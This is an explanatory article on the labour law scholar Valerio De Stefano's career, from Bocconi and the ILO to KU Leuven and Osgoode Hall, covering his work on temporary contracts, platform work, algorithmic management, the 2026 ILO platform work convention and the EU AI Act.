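# Valerio De Stefano: a career in labour law from Bocconi and the ILO to KU Leuven and Osgoode Hall

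## Who is Valerio De Stefano, and how was he trained?

Valerio De Stefano is an Italian labour law scholar. He is a professor at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto, where he holds the Canada Research Chair in Innovation, Law and Society. He writes mainly about platform work (paid work organised through a website or app) and about workers' rights when employers manage people with software and artificial intelligence.

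Readers concerned with AI at work know De Stefano mostly for his writing of the past ten years. The Labour Law Research Network's *De Stefano Valerio* page lists a 2016 collection on the gig economy and a 2018 paper called "Negotiating the algorithm". The newest item, from June 2026, analyses the platform work convention that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, had just adopted. He also wrote *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), a book on AI and algorithmic management, with Antonio Aloisi. Before turning to these subjects, he studied temporary work and dismissal law in southern Europe.

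De Stefano's official profile at Osgoode Hall Law School, *De Stefano, Valerio*, gives most of the dates of his career. An older curriculum vitae from the European Forum Alpbach, *Valerio De Stefano*, adds the years he began his doctorate and his work as a lawyer.

| Years | Post or degree | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Master's degree in law | Bocconi University, Milan |
| 2007–2011 | Doctorate in the law of business and commerce | Bocconi University |
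| 2007–2014 | Lawyer, part-time during the postdoctoral years | Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, Milan |
| 2011–2014 | Postdoctoral researcher | Bocconi University |
| 2012 | Visiting academic | University College London |
| 2013 | Postdoctoral member | Clare Hall, University of Cambridge |
| 2014–2017 | Officer | ILO, Geneva |
| October 2017–December 2021 | Research professor of labour law | KU Leuven, Belgium |
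| Since January 2022 | Professor of law, later also Canada Research Chair | Osgoode Hall Law School, Toronto |

### What the law makes of a delivery rider

Most of the legal questions in De Stefano's work are about people like a rider who delivers restaurant meals by bicycle in Milan. She logs in to an app that offers her orders, and the company pays her a fee for each trip.

If she were an ordinary employee, her boss would have the legal power to instruct, monitor and discipline her, powers that lawyers call managerial prerogatives. In exchange, she would have rights that a commercial contract does not normally contain, such as limits on working time, sick pay and protection against unfair dismissal. The employment relationship is the legal tie that gives her boss these powers and gives her these rights. *Inspection of the employment relationship*, a training module on labour inspection,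 describes it as the main way workers get the benefits of labour law and social security.

Most of that does not apply to a self-employed person. A typical example is a plumber who has her own tools, prices and customers, can turn down a job, and bears the loss in a slow month. Labour law mostly does not cover her because nobody directs her work. The rider's contract may class her as self-employed too, and then a broken wrist can mean no income. But if the company in fact sets her fee, directs how she works and penalises her for refusing orders, she may be an employee whatever the contract says. Lawyers call the wrong label misclassification, whether it is accidental or deliberate. The rider is a hard case because she can often choose when to log in, which looks like independence, but has little say over anything that happens afterwards.

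Between the secure office job and the independent plumber lies a good deal of other work. Non-standard employment is the general name for it: everything that departs from a full-time, open-ended job with a single employer. De Stefano's slides in the Albert Shanker Institute's *Legal implications and Regulatory Responses* divide it into four types:

- temporary employment, including fixed-term contracts and casual work
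- part-time and on-call work
- work involving several parties, such as agency work and subcontracting
- disguised employment and dependent self-employment, where a nominally independent worker relies on one client

Our rider could fall under any of these, depending on how the company draws up the papers. That is one reason De Stefano treats platform work as related to older insecure jobs. He distinguished two main forms of platform work in a Bocconi news item (Ciotto, *De Stefano Guest Editor to Analyze On Demand Economy*). In "crowd work", people do tasks online, possibly for a client on another continent. In "work on demand via apps", an app sends somebody to a physical place, as it does the rider. He complained there that people describe such activity as "tasks, gigs or favors" rather than work, which encourages the idea that labour law shouldn't apply to it.

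Algorithmic management is the use of software, including AI, to assign tasks, monitor and evaluate workers, set pay and impose discipline, as a supervisor would. For the rider, this means a program picks her orders and may cut off her account. The term also covers warehouses and offices, so an employee with a permanent contract can be managed this way too. The ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) lists digital management tools, along with non-standard jobs, among the changes reshaping how labour law applies in practice.

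A single rider has little hope of changing her fee or the way the app distributes orders. In collective bargaining, workers' organisations, usually trade unions, negotiate such conditions with employers. In much of continental Europe unions bargain for a whole industry at once, and one of De Stefano's early arguments depends on this.

### Bocconi, a law firm and two stays in England

De Stefano took both his law degrees at Bocconi, a private university in Milan best known for economics and business. He began assisting in labour law courses in 2006, the year of his master's degree, and stayed on to teach after his doctorate. Stefano Liebman headed labour law in the university's business law doctorate, according to Bocconi University's *CV del prof. Stefano Liebman* (2014). Liebman also ran the specialised labour law module in which De Stefano taught a class with Maurizio Del Conte, another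 Bocconi labour lawyer, in 2013/14. The module was built on judgments, according to its syllabus, Bocconi University's *Diritto del lavoro* (2014). Students read rulings of the constitutional, supreme and lower courts at home, then reconstructed the judges' reasoning in class, and De Stefano's own papers use case law in much the same way.

He had a second job for most of this time. *Valerio De Stefano*, a biography from Bocconi's Baffi Centre, places him at the Milan office of Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, a large international law firm, until 2014. A conference profile, also titled *Valerio De Stefano*, describes him as a former practitioner of labour law. None of the biographies names his clients or cases. Such work would at least have shown him how companies choose between types of contract, and his early papers pay unusual attention to employers' reasons for these choices.

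At University College London in 2012, De Stefano discussed his ideas with Nicola Countouris, a specialist in European labour law with whom he still writes. At Clare Hall, a Cambridge college, he wrote his main early paper, *A tale of oversimplification and deregulation* (2013). On its first page he thanks Countouris, Liebman, Del Conte and the Cambridge labour lawyer Simon Deakin. He took much of the paper's framework from Deakin's survey of theories about divided labour markets. He had presented the work that year at an ILO research workshop in Geneva. The ILO had already published one of his papers in 2009, while he was a doctoral student.

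De Stefano remained a teaching fellow at Bocconi after he left Milan for Geneva in 2014. He and Liebman were the two advisers on *Facing the challenges of platform-mediated labour*, Aloisi's (2018) Bocconi doctoral thesis on platform work and the employment relationship.

### The argument about temporary work

"Smuggling-in flexibility", the 2009 paper, starts from the question of why Italian employers like temporary contracts so much when they need a just cause to dismiss a fixed-term worker before the contract runs out. Part of the answer, as De Stefano restated it in 2013, is what he called an "implicit threat". A worker who hopes for a renewal will avoid annoying the person who decides on it. She may not claim her overtime or join the union, even though the law gives her both rights, and nobody has to threaten her. The employer therefore gets a more compliant worker, and more flexibility,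 than the contract alone would provide.

By 2013 the financial crisis had changed the debate. European institutions had come to see a two-tier labour market as the problem, with well-protected "insiders" on permanent contracts and "outsiders", many of them young people and women, passing from one temporary contract to the next. They blamed strict dismissal law, reasoning that employers avoid permanent contracts that are expensive to end. In 2011 the European Commission asked governments to "reduce over-protection of workers with permanent contracts" and give more protection to the rest. Italy, Spain and Portugal passed reforms along these lines.

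De Stefano checked the three countries' statutes to see whether the exchange had taken place, and found that the first half had. Before 2012, an Italian court could reinstate an unfairly dismissed employee of a larger firm with full back pay. The 2012 reform kept that remedy for discriminatory or retaliatory dismissals, left a narrower right to reinstatement in a few other cases, and otherwise replaced it with 12 to 24 months' salary. Spain cut severance pay on standard contracts from 45 to 33 days' wages per year of service.

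The second half was much less substantial. Italy tightened its rules on "project work", a form of semi-independent contract, but stopped requiring employers to give a reason for a first fixed-term contract of up to a year. It also lengthened the compulsory gap between fixed-term contracts from 10 or 20 days to 60 or 90, then restored the old gaps a year later. Portugal reduced severance for temporary workers too, from 36 days' wages per year to 20 for those on contracts of under six months. Only Spain increased severance for temporary workers, from 8 days to 12.

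De Stefano also thought the diagnosis was wrong. The insider-outsider theory came from the United States, where unions traditionally organised particular workplaces or occupations and could in principle keep other workers out. Unions that bargain for a whole industry have less reason to exclude workers and would find it harder to hide doing so. Dismissal law also does not divide Italian workers into the theory's two groups. Senior executives had no statutory right to reinstatement, but their contracts usually gave them generous protection. An unskilled worker in a firm without a union might be fully covered by the law and still have a poor job.

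De Stefano's own explanation draws on economists and sociologists of the 1980s and focuses on how firms organise production. Since the 1970s, large companies have kept their core activities and moved the rest to subcontractors and temporary staff. This peripheral work often needs little training, so the people who do it are easy to replace. He cites a figure that 71 per cent of Italian agency workers were in unskilled jobs in 2011. If that is the cause, making permanent employees easier to dismiss does not help peripheral workers, because firms can still replace them quickly.

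The same reasoning led him to reject the "single permanent contract", a popular proposal at the time. It would give every new employee an open-ended contract but delay full protection against dismissal, typically for two or three years. De Stefano expected employers to keep skilled staff past the deadline and dismiss unskilled staff shortly before it, who would then have to start the waiting period again in another job. The proposal also faced a legal obstacle. France had tried a similar contract with a two-year period, and its courts held that it breached an ILO convention that requires a valid reason for dismissal and a reasonable length for any probation. France repealed the contract in 2008.

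In the last and most original part of the paper, De Stefano argued that job security also protects employees' other rights. If it protected only income, as is commonly thought, good unemployment benefits could replace it. He relied on a series of rulings from the Italian Constitutional Court. In 1966 the court held that the time limit for claiming unpaid wages does not run while the employee is still in the job, because fear of dismissal may keep her from claiming. Later rulings made an exception for employees whom a court could reinstate, since they had less to fear. So Italian law itself treated protection against dismissal as necessary for using other rights. Without it, the rules on hours, sick pay and union membership are of little use to employees who are afraid to invoke them.

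The comparison of statutes is persuasive because anyone can check the figures. The evidence for the claim about fear is weaker. De Stefano wrote only that temporary workers "may feel forced" to give up rights, and the court's rule is a legal presumption about fear, not a measurement of it. He also conceded that easier dismissal would probably reduce the incentive to use temporary contracts. Someone who thinks this incentive is the main reason for temporary work could accept his account of the three reforms, blame governments for delivering half of the bargain, and still want the single contract.

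The paper appeared in the *Industrial Law Journal* in September 2014, and Todesco summarised it for Bocconi's readers in *Protection and Labor Market Segmentation*. De Stefano had tried out parts of the argument in Italian the year before, in a chapter on "good" and "bad" flexibility. The chapter was part of a commentary that Persiani, Ferrari, De Stefano and many others, including Liebman and Del Conte, wrote on the 2012 reform. Italian lawmakers took the opposite approach. *Last Labour Reforms In Italy* describes the 2015 decrees as a change in the basic model of the country's labour law, beginning with the employee's right to reinstatement.

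In the paper's closing pages, De Stefano moved from dismissal to the powers an employer holds every working day, and argued that employment protection exists partly to counterbalance them. The paper doesn't discuss software, but its argument extends easily to delivery riders. A rider has no renewal date to worry about, but the company can close her account and she can stop receiving orders. If she suspects that the app tracks who complains, she has the same reason to keep quiet as a temporary worker had in 2009.

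## What did he do at the ILO, and how did he later help shape its platform work convention?

De Stefano moved from Milan to the ILO's headquarters in Geneva in 2014. The ILO is unusual among UN agencies because employers and workers help governments make its rules. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the yearly International Labour Conference. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government.

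The delegates negotiate conventions, which are treaties on a single subject such as domestic work. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must bring their own law into line with it and accept ILO supervision, as MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu explain in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*. A few fundamental rights apply to all members, whether or not they have ratified the relevant conventions, including the freedom to organise and bargain collectively and protection from forced labour, child labour and discrimination.

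De Stefano worked in the ILO branch that deals with labour markets, labour relations and working conditions. In 2015, an ILO meeting of government, employer and worker experts agreed on a description of non-standard employment that included disguised employment. That July, De Stefano and Janine Berg, an ILO economist, gave a presentation on old and new forms of casual work in rich and developing countries. He drew on her research when he argued that nobody had shown that deregulation improves growth or employment, and in his 2026 work he still thanks her for her comments.

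At the same July conference he presented an early version of the paper that made his name in this field, and in November he presented it again at a University of Pennsylvania seminar on the gig economy. The seminar papers went into a 2016 special issue of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal*, which he guest-edited. The ILO published his own contribution as *The rise of the "just-in-time workforce"* (2016). De Stefano (2026) writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that it was the organisation's first paper on platform work.

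### The "just-in-time workforce"

The paper covers online crowdwork and work on demand via apps. De Stefano treated them together because in both, software finds a worker almost at once and the company pays only for the time spent on the job. He quoted the head of CrowdFlower, a crowdwork firm, who said that before the internet it was hard to hire someone for ten minutes and then fire them.

De Stefano called this commodification. Businesses buy labour in exact quantities, like any other good, and lose sight of the person who supplies it. He thought apps encourage customers to do the same. A customer who orders a ride with a tap may come to see the driver as part of the app and expect her to work as smoothly as software. If he has waited a long time for a car, he may give her a poor rating for a delay she did not cause. Her future work depends on her ratings, so this can cost her income.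 The company also needs fewer supervisors, because customers monitor the drivers for free.

The usual reply was that workers get flexibility in return. De Stefano accepted this in part, particularly for people who cannot leave home because of a disability. But he argued that competition pushes pay so low that many workers have to work very long hours, and that jobs often come up only at certain times of day. A crowdworker with clients in another time zone may have to work at night.

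He also denied that the gig economy was separate from the rest of the labour market and had its own needs. British zero-hours contracts and Italian on-call contracts already let employers call people in for a few hours without guaranteeing them more work. Such workers may miss out on maternity leave or paid holidays because they never complete the required length of service. Platform workers could have the same problem even if a court declared them employees. He expected the fear he had described among temporary workers to be stronger on platforms, where a company can simply close the account of someone who organises her colleagues.

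Much of the paper concerns misclassification. Platforms called their workers independent contractors, but De Stefano found that their own rules were often inconsistent with that label. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, told drivers to greet passengers with "a big smile and a fist bump". Uber reserved the right to dismiss drivers without giving a cause, and a federal court in California found that it regularly closed the accounts of those who fell below its standards. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, claimed to have no part in dealings between clients and workers, but its terms ruled out any employment relationship between them.

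In many countries the facts of the work override the label in the contract, so De Stefano concluded that existing law could already cover many of these people. He had shown that the argument was plausible, but the courts had not settled it, and the California court had held only that the Uber and Lyft cases should go to a jury. He also relied largely on American lawsuits and companies' terms of service, which are better evidence of how much control a company claims than of how most people on the platform experience it.

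### The case against a third category

The judge in the Lyft case thought the drivers fitted neither the employee nor the contractor category, and suggested they might need a new one with its own protections. Several economists and journalists had made similar proposals. De Stefano objected that people would also go to court over the definition of a new category. In Canada, Germany and Spain, for instance, dependent contractor status depends on earning a large share of one's income from one client, with thresholds between 50 and 80 per cent. A rider who splits her week between three apps could fail that test even if she depends entirely on platforms for her living.

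His main evidence came from Italy. In 1973 lawmakers extended some procedural rules to self-employed people who worked continuously for a client's business and did most of the work themselves. These workers lacked most labour rights and, at the time, required no social security contributions, so firms began to use the category for people who were really employees. The state introduced modest contributions in 1995, but the number of these workers kept rising. By 2012 there were about 1.5 million in a labour force of around 23 million.

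A supporter of the third category could answer that Italy's version attracted employers because it was so cheap, and that a category with substantial rights would not. A partial reply in De Stefano's paper is that the more the rights are worth, the more companies and workers will fight over who qualifies. He also feared that people who should count as employees would end up in the middle category. When Uber drivers sued in Britain, they claimed only the intermediate status of "worker", which brings a minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal, because they seemed unlikely to win full employee status. This shows how an intermediate status can limit what people ask for, though not that the drivers would have won more without it.

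De Stefano put forward his own proposals tentatively:

- People should call these activities work, so that customers and lawmakers treat them as such.
- Where certain signs of employment are present, the law could presume that a worker is an employee.
- Fundamental rights, along with health and safety protection, should apply to everyone who works, including the self-employed.
- Platforms should make ratings transparent, close accounts only for fair reasons and let workers take good ratings to another platform.
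- Governments should remove legal barriers to organising, such as antitrust rules that treat self-employed people who bargain together as a cartel.

### A draft for the unions

In 2023 the ILO's Governing Body announced that it would consider a convention on platform work. Early that year De Stefano, by then in Toronto, finished a complete draft, titled *Platform Workers Convention*. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), the main global union federation, and the International Lawyers Assisting Workers network (ILAW) had commissioned it. He released it only in June 2025, as the International Labour Conference began to negotiate the convention. He explained in Social Europe's *Shaping the Future of Digital Work* that the delay let the unions settle their own strategy.

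The draft went further than his 2016 proposals. It covered anyone who does platform work mainly through their own labour, unless they are genuinely running a business. These workers would get minimum pay and limits on working hours as well as fundamental rights. De Stefano borrowed wording where he could, often from the ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers. He adapted the articles on information, human oversight and explanation from the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which was then a proposal.

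Article 8 was much more his own. It prohibited a platform from using or significantly revising any algorithmic management system unless workers' representatives agreed. If the two sides could not agree, a public body could authorise the system or revision, but only if the platform met the convention's standards. This would have given unions real power over the software. But a company that often changes how it distributes rides would have had to negotiate or apply for permission for each significant change, and some labour ministries would have struggled to judge the applications.

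### What the Conference adopted

On 12 June 2026 the Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for platform work.

The Convention includes some of what De Stefano had asked for ten years earlier. It covers platform workers whatever their employment status, including on health and safety, and requires states to classify them mainly by the facts of the work. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, points out that it does not make them all employees or prohibit self-employment. Its pay rules are weaker than the draft's. Employees must receive at least any applicable minimum wage, but states only have to consider whether to apply similar rules to the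 self-employed.

The largest differences are in the articles on automated systems and the loss of an account.

| Subject | De Stefano's draft, Articles 7–11 | Convention No. 193, Articles 13–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a system | Agreement of workers' representatives, or else authorisation by a public body | No agreement or authorisation; states take measures to ensure "responsible use" |
| Information | Main parameters, their relative importance and the grounds for closing an account | Which automated systems the platform uses, and how far they affect working conditions and access to work |
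| Explanation | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Written explanation of significant adverse decisions, on request and without unreasonable delay |
| Review | Reply within a week; correction or compensation if the decision infringes rights | Review "as appropriate" of withheld pay, suspension, deactivation or termination |
| Human role | Oversight of all decisions affecting working conditions, by people able to reverse them | "Appropriate human involvement" |
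| Personal data | Bans on processing data about emotions, private conversations and union membership, among others | Use for a legitimate purpose, compatible with the Convention's rights; right to request access, correction and erasure |
| Closing an account | Protection modelled on the rules for dismissal | Prohibition of discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds |

### A driver loses her account

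Suppose a ride-hailing driver cancels several trips because the passengers never turn up. The company's fraud software wrongly flags the cancellations as cheating and closes her account.

Under the draft, the company could have used this software only with the agreement of workers' representatives or a permit, so somebody might have asked beforehand how it treats passengers who do not show up. The driver would have known the grounds for closure from her first working day. On Monday the company would owe her written reasons and a contact person to discuss them with. If she asked for a review, the company would have a week to reply. Her country would also have to work towards giving her the same protection against dismissal as other workers, which may include a valid reason, notice and severance pay. If the closure infringed her rights, the company would have to reverse it or, if that was impossible,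 compensate her. Another article lists restoring her ratings among the remedies.

Under the Convention, the company must have told her before she signed up that it uses automated systems and how far they affect her access to work. It doesn't need anyone's consent to use them. On Monday, the company may tell her nothing until she asks. She can then obtain a written explanation and, "as appropriate", a review, though the text sets no deadline in days. If the explanation mentions the cancellations, she can point out that the passengers were absent, and the company may restore her account. If it refuses, the Convention itself prohibits the closure only if the ground was discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. She should also have access to a fair way of resolving the dispute.

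Both versions depend on her country ratifying the convention and passing the necessary rules. An employee could also rely on national dismissal law in either case, so the difference matters most to a self-employed driver.

### How De Stefano reads the text

A week after the vote, De Stefano published his analysis of the Convention. Some of the protections he finds in it depend on how one reads a few words.

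One of them is "review". Article 15 requires states to ensure that platforms have appropriate human involvement when they provide explanations and reviews, but it does not specify what the person has to do. De Stefano reads it as requiring someone who can examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision. He reasons that a second automated check would rely on the same data and logic as the first, so it would not really be a review. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a legal commentary, keeps closer to the text and mentions only a review with "appropriate human involvement". A platform might argue that an employee who supervises the process satisfies this, even if she never looks at the driver's case. De Stefano's reading serves the article's purpose better, but a national law would do well to state it explicitly.

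De Stefano reads "unlawful" in Article 17 more ambitiously, to cover closures that are groundless, arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable, because these can violate general legal principles such as good faith. The article mentions none of this. In a country whose contract law requires good faith when a business ends a contract, the driver would have a strong argument. Where the law lets a company end a contract with a self-employed person for any reason, a closure could be arbitrary and still lawful. He also argues that "suspension" can include hiding a worker from customers or blocking her from the better jobs, which again goes beyond the express wording.

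The negotiating record helps less than usual with these questions. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14, 15 and 17 behind closed doors, so there are fewer public statements of what they meant. National courts and the ILO's supervisory bodies will have to rely mostly on the text.

De Stefano discloses in his analysis that he followed the negotiations in a technical capacity and assisted the Workers' Group, the workers' side of the Conference, at the ITUC's request. He is therefore not a neutral reader, and he presents his interpretations as personal views.

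His part in the process is well documented, but his effect on the wording is harder to establish. His draft and the Convention both provide for explanation and review, but De Stefano had adapted those parts from the EU proposal, and the negotiators could have done the same. The Convention omits the rule most closely associated with him, that workers must agree before a platform uses the software, so it gives unions no veto. He argues that Article 14 still supports bargaining over algorithms, because it ties their responsible use to fundamental rights, which include collective bargaining.

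### Objections and ratification

The United States government opposed the initial draft of the Convention and voted against the final text, according to MacDonald and colleagues, who write for Littler, an American law firm that represents employers. They describe the provisions on automated management as "very heavily contested". One objection was that the ILO's mandate covers labour standards but not technology. De Stefano answers that automated management systems decide pay, shifts and discipline, which unions and employers have always bargained over. His answer is convincing for Article 15, which concerns decisions about particular workers and sets no technical standard for software. The objection has more force against Article 14, because its duty of "responsible use" is vaguer.

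Companies also obtained a clause that protects their commercially sensitive information. A platform could cite it when a driver asks how the fraud software works. De Stefano insists that the clause cannot justify withholding information that workers need to exercise their rights, and he notes that Mexico's government made the same point during the negotiations.

Some governments with many platform workers abstained. India was one, as Jaiman and Garg (2026) discuss in *ILO'S Convention For Platform Workers*. Argentina also abstained and has yet to decide on ratification, according to Perfil's *Con participación argentina, la OIT impulsa un convenio para trabajadores en plataformas* (2026).

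No country was publicly known to have ratified the convention by early December 2026. MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens of countries to ratify it, including EU members, but think the United States is unlikely to. Union leaders in Mauritius met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a news item from BWI, the global building workers' union. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to bind any state before the end of 2027.

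## What did he research at KU Leuven, and who are his main collaborators?

De Stefano left the ILO in October 2017 for the Institute for Labour Law at KU Leuven, a Dutch-speaking university in Belgium. Until December 2021 he held a BOF-ZAP professorship, a research post paid for from the university's special research fund (BOF in Dutch). The Flemish research portal lists his topic as the protection of non-standard workers and the regulation of work in the digital era, which was close to his work in Geneva. By the time he left for Toronto, he was also writing about hiring software, office surveillance and warehouse robots.

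### Grants and colleagues

In 2018 the Research Foundation – Flanders gave him an Odysseus grant of 880,000 euros for an interdisciplinary project on platform workers, according to Osgoode Hall Law School. The project aimed to measure their working conditions and find ways to protect them, as Bruegel's *Valerio Michele De Stefano* describes it. His 2016 ILO paper had relied largely on lawsuits and companies' terms of service, so his work most needed such measurements. Researchers on a related Leuven project interviewed and observed platform workers in Belgium to study unpaid labour, how platforms control people and how people get around the rules.

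From 2020 to 2022 De Stefano also led Leuven's part of "Working, Yet Poor", a study of people who have jobs but remain poor. The European Union funded the study through its Horizon 2020 research programme.

Several doctoral projects developed alongside these grants. Ilda Durri asked whether the law on casual work could better protect platform workers. Harry Stylogiannis, a member of the institute from 2018 to 2022, studied the collective rights of the self-employed. The research portal lists De Stefano and Frank Hendrickx alongside both of them. Hendrickx is a Leuven labour lawyer who specialises in privacy at work, and De Stefano drew on Hendrickx's research in his own writing about surveillance. Another doctorate, from 2018 to 2023, dealt with robots and labour law.

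In 2021, De Stefano, Hendrickx and Mathias Wouters examined how the ILO's existing standards on employment agencies, home work and domestic work apply to platforms. De Stefano and Wouters later wrote a report for the European Parliament assessing the EU's plans to regulate algorithmic management, according to York University's news site YFile. KU Leuven gave De Stefano its Service to Society Award in 2020.

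### "Negotiating the algorithm"

In *Negotiating the algorithm*, De Stefano (2018) asked what the jobs left after automation would be like, while most research on automation around 2017 tried to estimate how many jobs machines would destroy. He had used the same title for a blog post in December 2017, two months after arriving in Leuven, and the ILO published the full paper. He doubted the common assumption that machines would take over the dull and dangerous tasks and leave people with the interesting ones, because the same technology also lets managers watch and direct people more closely.

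His examples extended far beyond delivery apps. Amazon stored goods in its warehouses in no apparent order, so workers relied on a device to direct them to the next item, and the system timed them. A company called Crossover sold software that produced a timecard every ten minutes from remote workers' keyboard activity, screenshots and webcam photos. Online platforms had long taken screenshots of freelancers' computers, and salaried staff now faced the same practice. Some firms used "sociometric badges", which inferred wearers' moods from the pitch of their voices without recording their words.

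De Stefano accepted that some monitoring helps workers. Records can show that an employee did her job properly, and a wearable device can warn of stress. Software might also be fairer than a prejudiced supervisor. But it can reproduce the prejudices of its designers or its data, and a system that adjusts its own criteria makes it even harder for a worker to find out why she received a poor score.

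The paper's legal argument centres on managerial prerogatives. De Stefano wrote that the law strengthens the employer as well as helping the worker, whereas many accounts treat employment as an exchange of labour for wages in which the law helps the weaker side. A company that wants something extra from a supplier needs the supplier's agreement, but it can simply tell an employee to do it. Businesses value this power because they don't have to renegotiate whenever circumstances change. He traced it partly to old British statutes under which courts could imprison servants who disobeyed or left their masters. On this view, one of labour law's main functions is to limit a power that the law itself supports, so the limits have to be strengthened if software increases that power.

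This is why he thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could not replace labour law. Some technology entrepreneurs had proposed one as an answer to automation. A monthly payment does not stop a manager from reading an employee's messages or setting an exhausting pace. A supporter could reply that a secure income lets people leave a bad employer, which would force employers to behave better. That is plausible for a harsh pace of work, which everyone notices, but less so for a biased scoring system, because employees are unlikely to resign over something they don't know about.

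De Stefano found some of the necessary limits in human rights law. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of Bărbulescu, a Romanian whose employer had read his messages and dismissed him for using the internet privately at work. The court allowed monitoring in principle but required it to be proportionate. National courts had to consider whether the employer had warned the employee, had a legitimate reason and could have used a less intrusive method. Such a ruling helps someone who can sue, but De Stefano wanted unions to influence the system before it harmed anyone.

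He therefore proposed that collective agreements cover the data an employer collects and how its software directs, evaluates and disciplines workers. For example, a warehouse's software might calculate that workers could collect items 5 per cent faster. Without an agreement, it might raise the target overnight, and workers would find out when they missed it. Under De Stefano's proposal, a manager would have to review the change first and be legally responsible for it. Any new criteria for scoring workers would have to be known to them and open to negotiation. He called this approach "human-in-command", a term he took from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body.

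His proposal had precedents in the laws of more than 60 countries, which already required employers to inform and consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, and in a 1982 ILO convention that expressly includes redundancies caused by technology. To answer the worry that such rules hold back innovation, he cited studies that link strong collective institutions to higher productivity and, in Germany, to stable employment during the financial crisis. These links are mostly correlations, and productive firms may find it easier to work with unions. The proposal also depends on unions having enough expertise to question the software. De Stefano acknowledged that training negotiators would be expensive, and he wanted general legislation alongside the agreements.

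In 2019 he edited a special issue of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* on AI and labour protection, which included a version of the paper. Wolters Kluwer published the plan for the issue, which brought together academics and ILO officials after a joint workshop in Geneva. The summary of Aloisi and De Stefano's *Introducing the algorithmic boss* (2021) states that "no economic sector is immune" to management by algorithm.

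### Would the AI Act limit national protection?

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classed AI systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring as "high-risk", so they would have to meet extra requirements. In Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, De Stefano welcomed this and the decision to cover self-employed platform workers. But he warned that the law might become a "ceiling" for labour protection when it should have been a "floor".

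He and Aloisi explained in *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights* (Social Europe, November 2021) that the danger lay in the draft's legal basis. The Commission relied on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows common rules for the single market. Where such rules fully cover a subject, member states generally cannot keep stricter ones. Yet several countries required employers to involve workers' representatives before introducing monitoring technology, and some gave the representatives a veto. A software company could have argued that its product met the EU requirements and that the national veto was an unlawful barrier to selling it. De Stefano and Aloisi asked for an explicit clause to protect national labour law.

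Article 2(11) of the Act as adopted in June 2024 lets the EU and member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allow more favourable collective agreements. This removes most of the danger De Stefano described. Because the clause refers to use "by employers", it less clearly covers a national rule on how developers must design the software, or one that protects self-employed people who have no employer.

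His other criticisms had mixed results.

| De Stefano's criticism in 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Providers assess their own workplace systems, with no outside body involved | Unchanged (Article 43) |
| Unions and works councils have no role | Employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system, but the Act does not make them negotiate (Article 26) |
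| Managers who oversee the system may lack the training and power to overrule it | The people in charge of oversight must have the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26) |
| Managers who disregard its output have no protection from reprisals | No express protection |

The European Trade Union Confederation also criticised the draft, objecting in *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* that it neglected the workplace. The new clause matches what De Stefano and Aloisi asked for, but that alone does not show that lawmakers took it from them.

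### Antonio Aloisi and the algorithmic boss

De Stefano advised Aloisi on his doctorate at Bocconi. Aloisi then held a fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence and moved to IE University in Madrid, where he is now a professor. In 2018 the two wrote a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the EU legal framework for digital labour platforms.

The following year they relaunched a set of ten proposals with Six Silberman, who worked for the German union IG Metall and helped run Turkopticon, a site where Amazon Mechanical Turk workers review clients. Aloisi, De Stefano and Silberman (2019), in *A manifesto to reform the Gig Economy*, addressed platforms and unions as well as lawmakers. Several proposals were quite specific:

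- If a client rejects finished work, the worker should be able to challenge the decision before independent arbitrators.
- People who use a platform for extra money should have the same standards as those who live on it.
- After a few months, workers should have guaranteed minimum hours based on their average over the previous quarter, as under a Dutch scheme for zero-hours contracts.

Under the last of these, a rider who had averaged 15 hours a week could expect about that much work in future. The manifesto was more accommodating on employment status. It called for established platforms to employ the people who do most of the work, but allowed them to use self-employed workers at busy times. That is hard to reconcile with De Stefano's view that the facts of the work should decide a worker's status, because a rider who works only on Friday evenings may follow exactly the same instructions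 as one who works all week.

*Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022) brought the two men's work on platforms and AI together for a wider readership. It mainly forecasts, according to IE University's *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, that digital tools are more likely to replace managerial roles and intensify work than to cause mass unemployment. A human supervisor can watch only a limited number of people, but software can monitor everyone all the time and combine the results with other data, for example to predict who is about to resign. The book argues that governments can and should control how employers use these tools, and it repeats the case against relying on a basic income.

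It came out a few months before ChatGPT, so its forecast about jobs is based on an older generation of AI. The argument about employers' power does not depend on that forecast, because even if AI replaced many workers, employers would still manage the rest and would have better software for doing so.

In *Media Review*, the management scholars Killoran and Park (2025) praised the book for its accessible style and for not treating algorithms as bad in themselves. They accepted the case for government intervention but thought the book said too little about companies' own responsibility, since nobody forces a firm to buy intrusive software. De Stefano's theory suggests an answer, which is that the law has to limit the power it gives employers because a company can drop a voluntary promise when profits fall. Still, managers make many choices that no statute will cover. The 2019 manifesto covered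 such choices more fully, recommending a code of conduct for platforms and citing firms that had chosen to hire their workers as employees.

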